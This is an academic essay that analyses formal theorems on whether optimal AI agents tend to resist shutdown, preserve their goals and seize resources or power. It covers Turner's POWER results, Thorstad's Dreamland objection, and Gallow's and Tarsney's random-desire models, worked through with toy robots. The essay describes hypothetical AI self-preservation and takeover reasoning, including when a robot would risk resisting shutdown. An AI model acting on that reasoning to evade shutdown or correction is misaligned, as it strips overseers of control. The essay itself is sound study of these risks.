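Working out how many goals favour resisting shutdown requires a list of goals and a way of counting them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) supplied both and proved a theorem about the count. Its first author, Alexander Turner, is the same person who complained that the debate about the coffee robot lacked formal grounding. The theorem comes close to settling the weak version of the claim about shutdown, which assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance and that resisting carries no penalty.

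### States, policies and discounting

In a Markov decision process, the kind of model that Russell used for the coffee robot, the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, not on how the agent got there. In the video game Pac-Man, the state is whatever is on the screen and the actions are the directions in which the player can move. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects for every time step it spends there. Turner and colleagues allow any finite number of states. (Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses finite decision trees instead, where only the final outcome has a value.)

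A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Comparing policies means adding up rewards that arrive at different times, and the discount rate, written γ, determines how much the later ones count. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 when it arrives one step from now and as about 0.35 when it arrives ten steps from now. An agent that passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on gets a total of

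R(*s*₀) + γR(*s*₁) + γ²R(*s*₂) + …

An optimal policy maximises this total, or its expected value when outcomes are random. When γ is near 0, only the next step's reward counts, and when γ is near 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones.

In a small example adapted from one in the paper, a robot stands at a fork with three ways to go. It can let its operators shut it down, which puts it in the shutdown state permanently. It can go into a room on the left, whose entrance leads to two end states, or a room on the right, whose entrance leads to three. The robot can't leave either room, and once it reaches an end state it stays there.

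### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many different reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V* is the total reward that an optimal policy would collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into a weighted average per step, since the total itself would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

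Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A robot in the shutdown state collects the same reward *r* at every step, which adds up to *r*/(1 − γ). The formula converts this back to *r*, which averages 1/2. At the entrance to the left room, the robot can choose the better of two end states, so the formula gives the larger of two draws. The largest of *n* draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 2/3 for two draws and 3/4 for three.

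| | Shutdown | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| End states | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power on arrival | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Probability that going there is optimal, γ near 1 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| The same, γ near 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With γ near 1, nearly all the robot's reward comes from the end state it settles in. The six end states are equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal is 5/6. With γ near 0, the robot compares only the three states it can reach in one step, and the extra end states make no difference.

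In this example, resisting does not reduce the robot's reward. Suppose instead that it reduces all later reward by a fraction *c*. The probability that resisting is still better is then (1 − *c*) × 5/6, which is 75 percent if the robot loses a tenth of its later reward. So with five other end states to choose from, staying on is better under most of these reward functions as long as the loss is less than 40 percent.

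The result does not follow simply from defining power as doing well. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one road leads to a junction from which the agent can reach three end states, while another leads directly to two of the three. The agent has more power at the junction, 3/4 against 2/3. But two times out of three the best end state is on the direct road, and going through the junction would be a detour.

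### What "most" means

The figure of 5/6 depends on drawing every reward independently from the same distribution. Early versions of the theorem needed that assumption too. The later version instead requires a symmetry between what an agent can do after one choice and what it can do after another.

Turner and colleagues describe an option by how long the agent would spend in each state, with later steps counting less. If γ is 0.9 and the agent settles in one of the left room's end states, the fork gets a weight of 1, the entrance 0.9 and the end state 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. One set of options *contains a copy* of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first.

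In the example, the right room contains a copy of the left. We can show this by swapping the two entrances and each of the left room's end states with one of the right room's, leaving the right room's remaining end state unchanged. The reverse isn't true, because the left room has too few end states to contain a copy of the right.

One can swap the rewards in the same way. Suppose the left room's end states are worth 0.9 and 0.2, and the right room's are worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. A patient robot goes left. After the swap, the left room has 0.5 and 0.6 and the right room has 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, so the robot goes right. The swap turns every reward function that favours the left room into a partner that favours the right, and no two of them share a partner. But some reward functions that favour the right room have no such partner favouring the left, because if the right room's remaining end state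 has the highest reward, the robot goes right both before and after the swap.

This is the idea behind the proof. A permutation of a reward function reshuffles which states get which rewards, and the *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all its permutations. Turner and colleagues compare "most" to a vote in which each member of the orbit has one vote. For two quantities *f* and *g* that depend on the reward function, *f* ≥most *g* means that in every orbit

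(number of members with *f* > *g*) ≥ (number of members with *f* < *g*)

The definition also works for an observer who has only a probability distribution over the agent's possible reward functions. In that case, one permutes the distribution instead of a single reward function.

Two of the paper's results hold for every discount rate from 0 to 1:

1. If the options at state *s* contain a copy of the options at state *s*′, then POWER(*s*, γ) ≥most POWER(*s*′, γ).
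2. Let P(*a*, γ) be the probability that action *a* is optimal. If the options after *a* contain a copy of the options after *b*, and the agent can reach the states that follow them only by taking *a* or *b* now, then P(*a*, γ) ≥most P(*b*, γ).

States with more options tend to give an agent more power, and keeping more options open tends to be optimal. The copy only needs to include options that would be the single best choice under some reward function.

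### The result about shutdown

Neither result covers shutdown in the robot example. With γ at 0.9, going straight to shutdown puts a weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 on a single state. No option in either room puts that much weight on one state, because the robot has to spend a step at the entrance first. Thorstad restates the theorem in a simplified form and applies it to a similar example at every discount rate, which is slightly too strong.

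Turner and colleagues prove the result about shutdown for agents that maximize their average reward over the long run, which amounts to a discount rate of 1. For such an agent, a step at the entrance makes no difference. Their main theorem is, roughly, that if one set of places to settle contains a copy of another, settling somewhere in the first set tends to be optimal. It follows that if the agent could settle in at least two different states, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to settle somewhere else. The agent may still visit that state, as a robot may pause in the middle of a room and move on. But it can't move on from shutdown, so to settle anywhere else it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

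"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies its theorems to Pac-Man. Suppose going left kills the player, and the game then stays on its final screen. The player can reach thousands of other situations by going another way. For most reward functions it is optimal not to go left, even though hardly any of those functions resemble the game's normal score.

The theorem guarantees only that at least half of the reward functions in each orbit favour keeping options open, with ties counted in favour, which is a lower share than in the robot example. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised the guarantee to at least three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in the original paper's small environment, which has three states besides shutdown where the agent can stay put. In the robot example, for any reward function that gives the six end states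 different rewards, the highest reward lands on shutdown in 120 of the 720 possible arrangements, so five-sixths of them favour staying on.

This result improves on imagining a chess robot because it gives a reason to expect resistance to shutdown that doesn't depend on fear of death or on the choice of example. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent can see the whole state of its world and behaves optimally, and they point out that learned policies are rarely optimal. They say that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

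### The earlier model of resources

Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already built a model that deals with resources directly.

In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, such as the one where humans live. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each of them. Its resources determine which actions it can take, and some actions produce more resources. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for the final state of each region. It chooses the available strategy with the highest total utility.

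A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that never leaves the agent with fewer resources and at some point gives it more. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually repay the energy that went into them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about when the agent will help itself:

1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there fits with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
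2. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then *every* optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
3. This remains true if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's condition could matter to it.

For example, suppose the agent can reach a utility of 100 elsewhere without touching our region, and 130 by using resources from it. If our region's condition can change the agent's utility by at most 20, every optimal strategy takes some of those resources, because the gain of 30 elsewhere is larger than any possible loss in our region. If it can change the agent's utility by 50, the theorem doesn't settle whether every optimal strategy takes any.

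These theorems are less alarming than they sound, because they don't specify how much the agent takes. Putting one solar panel on an unused roof would count. The alarming behaviour comes from an example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to end with as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others.

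If the agent places no value on our region and there are enough 0s elsewhere to turn into 1s, it burns all of our bits, or all but one. If it does value our region, it turns our bits into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one as a 0.

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would have no reason to compete with us. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that abundant energy elsewhere would protect us only if taking ours used more resources than it gained. They doubt that it would, because each square metre of land gets about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. They reply similarly to people who expect machines to trade with us, arguing that a machine would do so only while trading got it more than seizing things would.

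Thorstad (2024) replies in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that we already knew this. He cares little about the welfare of coffee beans, for example, and grinds them up every morning. He says the question was whether a wide range of agents would treat us that way, including agents that do care about us. He adds that the weight on our region is set outside the model, presumably by the designers, who could make it large.

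The first point seems right. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to gather resources, but their model can't be used to count agents. The second is less convincing. In the Bit Universe, a large weight makes the agent fill our region with 1s, which is good for us only if we like 1s. The designers would have to get both the weight and the agent's idea of a good region right. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares assert, and don't prove, that an agent's preferences would be unlike ours.

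We can also learn little about shutdown from the model. The agent acts on the universe from outside and can't be damaged by anything in it, unless the modeller adds a special state after which the agent's actions have no effect. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this solution ad hoc. They also acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient, and that real regions affect one another.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

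Thorstad calls one of his objections to the theorem about options *premise shifting*. Carlsmith's argument requires the claim that systems will pursue goals in catastrophic ways, and a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't support that claim. The theorem helps to answer people who say that we could always switch off a system that was trying to take over, but this use of it assumes that the system is already trying to take over.

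He considers two ways of closing the gap. One is to argue that an agent has to control as many resources as possible to keep its options open. But Gallow points out that wiping out or subduing humanity also closes some options, since it leaves the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent may value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

The other way is to say that the theorem is about power, which is what we were worried about, but this uses "power" in two different senses. In the theorem, an agent has power if it is in a good position to achieve its goals, which might be to help people or to save the whales. Thorstad notes that an agent could even seek power in this sense by shutting itself down. The definition allows this because, if we are certain that an agent gets a reward only in the shutdown state, the formula gives no state more power than shutdown.

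This objection is hard to answer as a criticism of the step to catastrophe, and Turner and colleagues don't really try. They say they do not yet understand when seeking power would disempower other agents. But the objection doesn't affect the claim that agents with most goals would avoid being shut down, because that is almost exactly what the theorem is about. The theorem counts the reward functions of agents that want something harmless and would resist shutdown anyway, as well as those of agents that are already dangerous.

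### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad has another objection that does affect the claim about shutdown, because it is to the method of counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with a network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other, but it can never leave.

Suppose Dreamland has 20 states. The robot at the fork now has 25 possible end states: 20 in Dreamland, two in the left room and three in the right. With independent rewards and γ near 1, the probability that entering Dreamland is optimal is 20/25, or 80 percent. The same reasoning that implied resistance to shutdown now implies that most agents will enter Dreamland and stay there for ever.

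Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If defenders accept the prediction, the danger is easy to remove, because we can give every AI system a Dreamland and tell it how to get there. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see that all 20 states are much the same and value them about equally, they give up the assumption behind the count. They then can't rely on there being one shutdown state and many alternatives, because the alternatives might be much the same to the agent too.

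The robot example shows how much depends on this. In each row below, γ is near 1 and the two rooms are as before, except where stated:

| What the model assumes | Probability that shutdown, or what replaces it, is optimal |
|---|---|
| One shutdown state and independent rewards everywhere | 1/6, or 17% |
| The end states within each room always share a reward | 1/3, or 33% |
| All five end states outside shutdown share a reward | 1/2, or 50% |
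| The designers add 0.5 to the reward for shutdown | 66% |
| Shutdown leads to one of 20 states, and chance decides which | About 4% |
| Shutdown leads to 20 states, and the agent decides which | 20/25, or 80% |

An agent whose reward depends on a few broad features of the world is closer to the second or third row than to the first. Suppose its reward depends only on whether the lights are on, and they are on in both rooms and off after shutdown. The agent can then reach five end states, but these give only two distinct outcomes.

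The permutation version of the theorem seems to avoid this problem, since it holds for any distribution of rewards. But it avoids it only by giving every permutation one vote. Take the row where the designers add 0.5 to the reward for shutdown. The orbit includes that arrangement along with others in which the extra 0.5 lands on some other state, and the vote treats them all alike. To turn the vote into a probability, one has to assume that the permutations are equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution guarantee this, but real designers don't hand out rewards to states by lot. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. (Whether trained systems have typical reward functions at all is a further question, and Turner has since attached a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental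 in MDPs*, an informal account of the work, calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment".)

### What a defender can say

A defender can start by denying that we may divide up states however we like. Once we know how a machine represents its surroundings and what its actions do, the number of states it can reach is a fact about the machine. Someone could describe the end of a Pac-Man game as trillions of slightly different "game over" screens, but these aren't trillions of options because the player can't choose among them. The last two rows of the table support this. Splitting shutdown into 20 states makes it much *less* likely to be optimal if chance picks the state, because an average of 20 rewards is rarely the best available. Shutdown becomes more likely to be optimal only if the agent can choose the state. Real shutdown gives a machine no such choice, whereas Dreamland gives it 20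 options. On this view, more agents would choose Dreamland because it offers them something that shutdown doesn't.

That reply addresses the complaint about arbitrary descriptions but not the worry about independence, because 20 ways of counting sheep may all be real options and still be worth the same to nearly every agent.

A better reply, which doesn't involve counting states, is that a machine that stays on can usually switch itself off later. If it is patient, it loses nothing by waiting, so staying on is at least as good as shutting down under every reward function of the kind in the theorem. This is true however we divide up the states and however the rewards are related. The same reasoning applies to Dreamland. An agent that stays in the outside world can presumably count sheep in all 20 ways and do other things too, so if sheep-counting is worth the same in both places, entering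 Dreamland is never better than staying out.

This argument holds only if staying on, or staying out, doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Suppose that the 20 ways of counting sheep and the five other end states all have independent rewards, and that an agent outside can reach all 25. If staying out doesn't reduce later reward, it is strictly better for 20 percent of reward functions and makes no difference for the rest. If it reduces later reward by a tenth, it is better for only about 2 percent. With ordinary shutdown, resisting was still better for 75 percent of reward functions after the same reduction. The difference comes entirely from how many separately valued outcomes the model includes for each option.

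## Testing the thesis with randomly chosen desires

Turner and colleagues' shutdown theorem applies to agents that collect a reward at every step. Many goals don't take that form. For example, someone who wants to keep a promise cares how a whole course of events turns out, not about a running total of rewards. Gallow and Tarsney dropped the reward model and asked what we should expect an expected-utility maximizer to choose if we know nothing about its desires and treat them as a random draw.

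As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents it, the usual argument for expecting resistance to shutdown relies on the inference from goal realization to goal pursuit that Thorstad questions. A calculation with random desires can test that inference, because expected utility accounts for an act's drawbacks and everything else the agent wants.

### What counts as a random desire

Gallow uses Sia again, the agent he sent out for milk, but now nobody knows what she wants. He calls a complete way that history could go a *world*. A desire function *D* gives each world *W* a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies her. The expected utility of an act *A* is

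Σ *D*(*W*) × *P*(*W* | *A*)

where *P*(*W* | *A*) is the probability that Sia gives to *W* on the supposition that she does *A*. Gallow counts her desires as randomly sampled if our beliefs about them meet three conditions:

1. We expect every world to satisfy her equally well. Call this common expected value μ.
2. Our probabilities are symmetric around μ, so a world is as likely to beat μ by a given amount as to fall short by that amount.
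3. Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

He also assumes that each world includes a record of what Sia chose, so two different acts never lead to the same world. He calls such a choice a *grand-world* decision. Suppose she can get coffee either by locking the door or by leaving it open. Coffee with the door locked and coffee with the door open are then different worlds, and by the third condition how much she likes one is no guide to how much she likes the other, which matters a great deal for shutdown.

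### Two acts, and more than two

The simplest result is that Sia is exactly as likely to prefer *A* to *B* as *B* to *A*, whatever the two acts are. This is because the difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of the amounts by which each world's utility is above or below μ. These amounts are independent, and each is as likely to be positive as negative, so their weighted sum is also as likely to be positive as negative.

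So if Sia must choose between letting her operators shut her down and locking the door, and each act has fixed consequences, the chance that she locks the door is 50 percent. This is consistent with the figure of 5/6 for the robot at the fork, because the robot prefers shutdown to any one of its five other end states half the time, but prefers it to all five only one time in six.

With three or more acts, Sia tends to favour those that leave less to chance. To prove this, Gallow assumes in addition that the value of every world comes from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of *A* then has a standard deviation of

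σ × √(Σ *P*(*W* | *A*)²)

The square root equals 1 if *A* leads to one world for certain, and it shrinks as *A* spreads its probability over more worlds. An average of many random numbers is rarely the highest or lowest of the values being compared, so an act with scattered consequences is rarely the best or the worst one.

In Gallow's example, the probabilities that three acts are best are 38, 33 and 29 percent. The following choice gives the same figures:

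| Act | Possible worlds | Square root | Probability that it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the operators shut her down | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| Lock the door | 2, equally likely | 0.71 | 33% |
| Escape through the window | 4, equally likely | 0.5 | 29% |

Here shutdown is the most likely single choice, though there is still a 62 percent chance that she resists in one way or the other. Shutdown may not be the most predictable option in a real case, but Gallow points out that protecting the life of a highly novel and disruptive agent may well leave more to chance than ending it.

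He also proves that in a grand-world decision with *n* acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2^(*n* − 1) of being chosen, which is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four. An act comes close to this minimum when it leaves nearly everything to chance and its rivals leave nothing to chance. Its expected utility is always about μ, so it is chosen only if every rival's expected utility falls below μ. For ten acts the minimum is only 0.2 percent, so the result does little to rule out strong convergence when an agent has many options.

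When Gallow says Sia is *biased* towards an act, he means only that its probability is higher than 1/*n*. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't likely to pick either.

### Choices that lead to more choices

Self-preservation matters mostly because of what an agent can do afterwards, so the more important results are about decisions in several stages. There are two main views of how a rational agent makes such decisions. A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want to do later and plans around that.

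Suppose Sia wants only paperclips. The difference between a resolute and a sophisticated Sia shows up in a game where, yesterday, an infallible predictor gave her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would hand one back at the end. Before deciding whether to hand one back, she can give up 90 to avoid learning the prediction. A resolute Sia keeps the 90, hands one back as planned and finishes with 99. A sophisticated Sia of the kind Gallow describes knows that if she learned the prediction, she would refuse to hand one back, and that the predictor would have foreseen this and given her nothing. So she gives up 90 to stay ignorant, hands one back and finishes with 9.

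Resolute and sophisticated agents behave alike for most purposes. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. Nine of the ten plans begin by waiting, so if the plans are equally likely, a resolute Sia waits on the first day with a probability of 90 percent. A sophisticated Sia takes the first prize only if she prefers it to the best of the other nine, which happens one time in ten, so she also waits with a probability of 90 percent. Both are biased towards choices that allow more choices later, although Gallow warns that the size of the bias may differ between them in other decisions.

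The same reasoning supports one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of final goals. Suppose that Sia will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and that she can first swap her desires for new ones that favour *a*. If she keeps her present desires, she gets whichever she prefers of *a* and *b*, with her desires unchanged. If she swaps them, she gets *a* with her desires changed. Gallow shows that she is more than 50 percent likely to keep them. If the values she assigns to these three possible worlds all come from the same distribution, the probability is two-thirds. This result assumes that Sia judges the swap by her present desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rationality requires her to protect those desires.

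Sia does not always do best by keeping her goals. Suppose her only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it makes her want to press the right one instead, and pressing the right one changes her back. Her best policy then involves changing her goals over and over.

### Why Gallow doesn't call this survival or power

Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false. If Sia improves her own mind, she probably leaves more to chance, since she can't predict what a cleverer version of herself would choose. Killing everyone might make the later course of history more predictable, but a plan to do it would depend on how people fought back, which is hard to predict. Killing everyone might also leave her with fewer choices, because she would no longer face the decisions that other agents force on her.

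He uses Russian roulette to argue that a bias towards more choices is not a bias towards survival. At each stage Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round that has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With at most five rounds there are six plans, and in five of them she plays the first round. If all six are equally likely, she has an 83 percent chance of playing it.

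This example depends heavily on the rule that the safe option ends the game. In real life, staying safe usually leaves an agent with plenty to choose from. Suppose that the safe option and surviving one round each lead to a choice among five new end states, and that every value is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of five such numbers averages 5/6, so the safe option is worth 0.83 on average. Playing is worth

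1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 5/6 = 0.78

and more than half of random agents now play safe. Gallow is right that the two biases are different and can come apart. But they come apart here because he attached the extra choices to the dangerous option, and shutdown usually works the other way round.

Gallow's result about desires concerns resistance to retraining, so it doesn't cover an agent that people switch off for good. He grants that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut her down in order to change what she wants. But when a reader suggested that preserving a goal implies preserving oneself, Gallow answered that an agent that dies "hasn't retained her desires, but neither has she changed them".

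### The objection that the convergent acts are missing

Gallow had posted a draft of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on LessWrong in June 2023. One reader objected that none of his models contains anything like the acts on Bostrom's list. Acts such as gathering resources or improving technology put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later, but a model of a single choice between acts with fixed consequences includes no later choices in which the agent could use that advantage.

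The reader proposed a model in which the state of the world is a list of 1,000 numbers and the agent has a million turns. On each turn, the agent can either change one number by 0.01 or improve its technology, which makes every later change 0.1. Its utility function is random and defined over the whole history. The reader expected nearly every agent to improve its technology early on.

Gallow replied that his proofs covered *every* decision, including this one. Any particular plan that begins with better technology is exactly as likely to be better than any particular plan without it as to be worse. He thought there might be more plans that begin with better technology, which would create a bias towards it, but that their results might be less predictable, which would create a bias against it. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

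The reader accepted the claim about pairs of plans but said the relevant question is whether the *best* plan begins with better technology. For almost every agent, it could, even though each pair of plans is evenly matched. The reader added that one can make the results fully predictable and keep the number of available acts the same, so that neither of Gallow's biases applies.

The reader's expectation also depends on an assumption that Gallow rejects. Suppose an agent can reach four end states by small changes, and four others by improving its technology first. If the agent's values for all eight are independent, the best one requires better technology half the time, so there is no convergence. Now suppose the four small changes produce nearly identical results, which the agent values equally, while the other four results are very different from one another. Better technology then gives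 the agent four chances at a high value, while the small changes give it only one, so improving technology first is best 80 percent of the time.

On this account, technology is useful because it lets an agent reach results that differ in ways the agent cares about. Gallow's third condition rules this out because it treats the smallest difference between two worlds as a total one. Other readers of the draft also found that condition implausible, since we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. Gallow answered that he had chosen the most natural way he could find to spread probability over desires, and invited critics to propose a better one. That is a reasonable challenge, and the defenders of convergence had not been very clear about what they meant by "most goals". Allowing similar outcomes to have similar values made resistance to shutdown less common in the Dreamland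 case but makes the pursuit of technology more common here, so relaxing the condition doesn't favour either side in general.

### Tarsney's three strengths of convergence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* assumes less about desires than Gallow does. Tarsney considers decision trees in which an agent makes choices, chance events happen, and the agent ends up at one of a finite set of at least three final outcomes. A *random agent* maximizes expected utility, breaks ties at random, and has a utility function drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. First, swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely function. Second, every region of possible utility functions has a nonzero probability. Third, the probability of drawing an agent that is indifferent between all the outcomes is zero. Tarsney does not require the utilities of different outcomes to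 be independent.

Now give the agent two options, one of which leads to a position with more of some good thing, such as power. Tarsney defines three claims about that good thing:

- It is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the option with more of it.
- It is *strictly* convergent if a random agent is always more likely to choose that option.
- It is *absolutely* convergent if a random agent chooses that option with probability 1.

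Each claim has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

Power, for Tarsney, is the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. He calls an assignment of probabilities to the outcomes a *lottery*. Each strategy that an agent could follow from a given position produces a lottery, and an agent has more power if it can produce a wider range of them. "Wider" can mean several things:

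| Notion of power | Position X gives more power than position Y if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie inside X's range, away from its edges | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X would include Y's lotteries, and others, if some outcomes swapped labels | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Y's lotteries would lie inside X's range if some outcomes swapped labels | Strict |

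### How the proofs work for a robot facing shutdown

Suppose the chess robot cares only about what happens to the club's back room. If the operators shut the robot down, the room has a 50 percent chance of becoming a café, a 30 percent chance of becoming a library and a 20 percent chance of becoming an office. The probabilities are the same if the robot stays on and does nothing, but staying on also lets it lobby the committee.

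In the inclusion case, suppose lobbying can only move ten percentage points from the library to the café. Staying on can't be worse than shutdown, because the robot can still do nothing. A robot that prefers the café does better by staying on, while one that prefers the library gains nothing and decides by tossing a coin. If no robot is indifferent between the two, half of random robots have a reason to stay on and half of the rest stay on by chance, so 75 percent resist shutdown.

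The general proof works the same way. Suppose X offers a lottery that Y doesn't. Because an agent can randomize between strategies, Y's lotteries form a convex region, and a flat boundary can always separate such a region from a point outside it. The direction perpendicular to that boundary corresponds to a utility function under which the extra lottery has higher expected utility than everything in Y. This is still true if the utility function changes slightly, so X is strictly better for a whole region of utility functions, and the second condition gives every region some probability. X and Y tie for all other utility functions, so a random agent is more likely to choose X.

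For interiority, suppose lobbying can move ten points between *any* two of the outcomes. Any robot that isn't indifferent between all three can then take ten points from the outcome it likes least and give them to the one it likes most, so it strictly prefers to stay on.

The robot will also accept some risk to stay on. If it gives the café a utility of 1, the library 0.5 and the office 0, shutdown has an expected utility of 0.65 and staying on has 0.75. Suppose an attempt to stay on has a probability *p* of annoying the committee so much that the room is certain to become an office. The robot still resists if (1 − *p*) × 0.75 is more than 0.65, so *p* must be below about 13 percent.

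Tarsney applies this argument to survival in general. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, given what he calls "a modicum of idealization." He makes a similar argument about free information, since an agent that learns something can always ignore it. The argument also covers money and energy if they make an agent better at achieving any end, though he regards that assumption as a bigger idealization.

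These two results don't depend on how one counts outcomes, and neither does the argument that a machine which stays on can usually switch itself off later. The proofs of the two results don't require the distribution to treat all outcomes alike.

However, they rarely apply exactly. Tarsney says that real options will rarely if ever be ranked by inclusion or interiority, because nearly every choice closes off something. If the robot refuses to be switched off, for example, the committee may stop trusting it, and then doing nothing would no longer lead to the same probabilities as shutdown would have.

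### Options that power can't rank

The permuted notions of power cover more cases because they compare how much an agent can do and ignore which outcomes it can affect, but they support weaker predictions. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, going down offers everything that going up does and more. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down, so the extra power doesn't make going down more likely.

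Permuted interiority solves this problem by requiring that X contain a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, along with the lotteries surrounding that copy. A random agent is equally likely to prefer Y's lotteries or the copy. Some agents only slightly prefer Y's, and for them some of the surrounding lotteries in X are better than either. These agents choose X, so a random agent is more likely to choose X than Y.

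Tarsney proves that no single number can measure the power of every position, because no complete ranking of positions by power is possible. Suppose there are ten outcomes and the agent must choose between two kinds of influence. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one outcome to 25 percent and leave the other nine with about 8.3 percent each.

| Agent | Expected utility of striking one out | Expected utility of raising one |
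|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Nearly all random agents choose the first option if nearly all are easy to please, and the second if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's conditions allow distributions arbitrarily close to either case. So unless we know something about where the agents' desires come from, we can't call either option more powerful in a sense that predicts what random agents will do.

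This could easily happen with shutdown. Operators might promise a robot that they will rule out the future it likes least if it accepts shutdown, while resisting would make its favourite future three times as likely as each of the others. Whether most robots would resist then depends on whether most are hard to please.

### Agents close to absolute power

The problem disappears when an agent has *absolute power*, meaning it can bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any expected-utility maximizer, and almost every other position is worse. Expected utility changes smoothly as the range of lotteries available to an agent changes, so being able to bring about nearly anything with near certainty is almost as good.

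How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on how well it expects to do without it. Suppose utility runs from 0 for the agent's worst outcome to 1 for its best. If a failed attempt leads to the worst outcome, the agent tries only if the chance of success is higher than its present expected utility. An agent that expects 0.5 needs a chance above 50 percent, and one that expects 0.95 needs a chance above 95 percent.

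Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a useful guide if some future systems will have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It is much less useful if they will operate in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and have to give things up to get ahead. The prediction is therefore strongest for the systems that people worry about most, and evidence about how weaker systems behave may not apply to them.

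One agent's power, in his sense, needn't reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza are all so timid that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks agents compete for power, at least partly, when they want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves it to others to work out when an agent would do best by disempowering the rest.

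### The same robot under both sets of assumptions

This test applies both models to the robot and the back room, with every value a random number between 0 and 1. To stay on, the robot must lock the door. In the first column of figures, the robot cares only about the result, as in Tarsney's model. In the second, each combination of an act and a result has its own independent value, as in Gallow's. Shutdown still gives a 50 percent chance of the café, 30 percent of the library and 20 percent of the office. Such a gamble beats five other end states less often than the single shutdown state at the fork did.

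| What locking the door gives the robot | Only results matter | Acts and results matter together |
|---|---|---|
| One different but fixed set of probabilities | 50% | 50% |
| A later choice among five end states that shutdown can't produce | 92% | 92% |
| The power to move ten points between any two outcomes | Practically 100% | About 58% |

The models agree in the first two rows, so Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The models differ in the last row because Tarsney's robot can get everything that shutdown offers by staying on and doing nothing. Gallow's robot can't, because a world where the café opens after the robot locked the door is different from one where it opens after the robot was switched off, and the robot may value them very differently. In a grand-world decision, the outcomes of one act are never available through another, so Tarsney's two strongest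 results never apply.

Tarsney's assumption is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. They claimed that an agent would resist shutdown *for the sake of* something else, and a random desire for locked doors is irrelevant to that claim. Gallow's assumption rightly allows that an AI system might be averse to obstructing its operators whatever the result. But it goes too far in making every combination independent, because a robot that wants a café would normally want one whether or not the door was locked.

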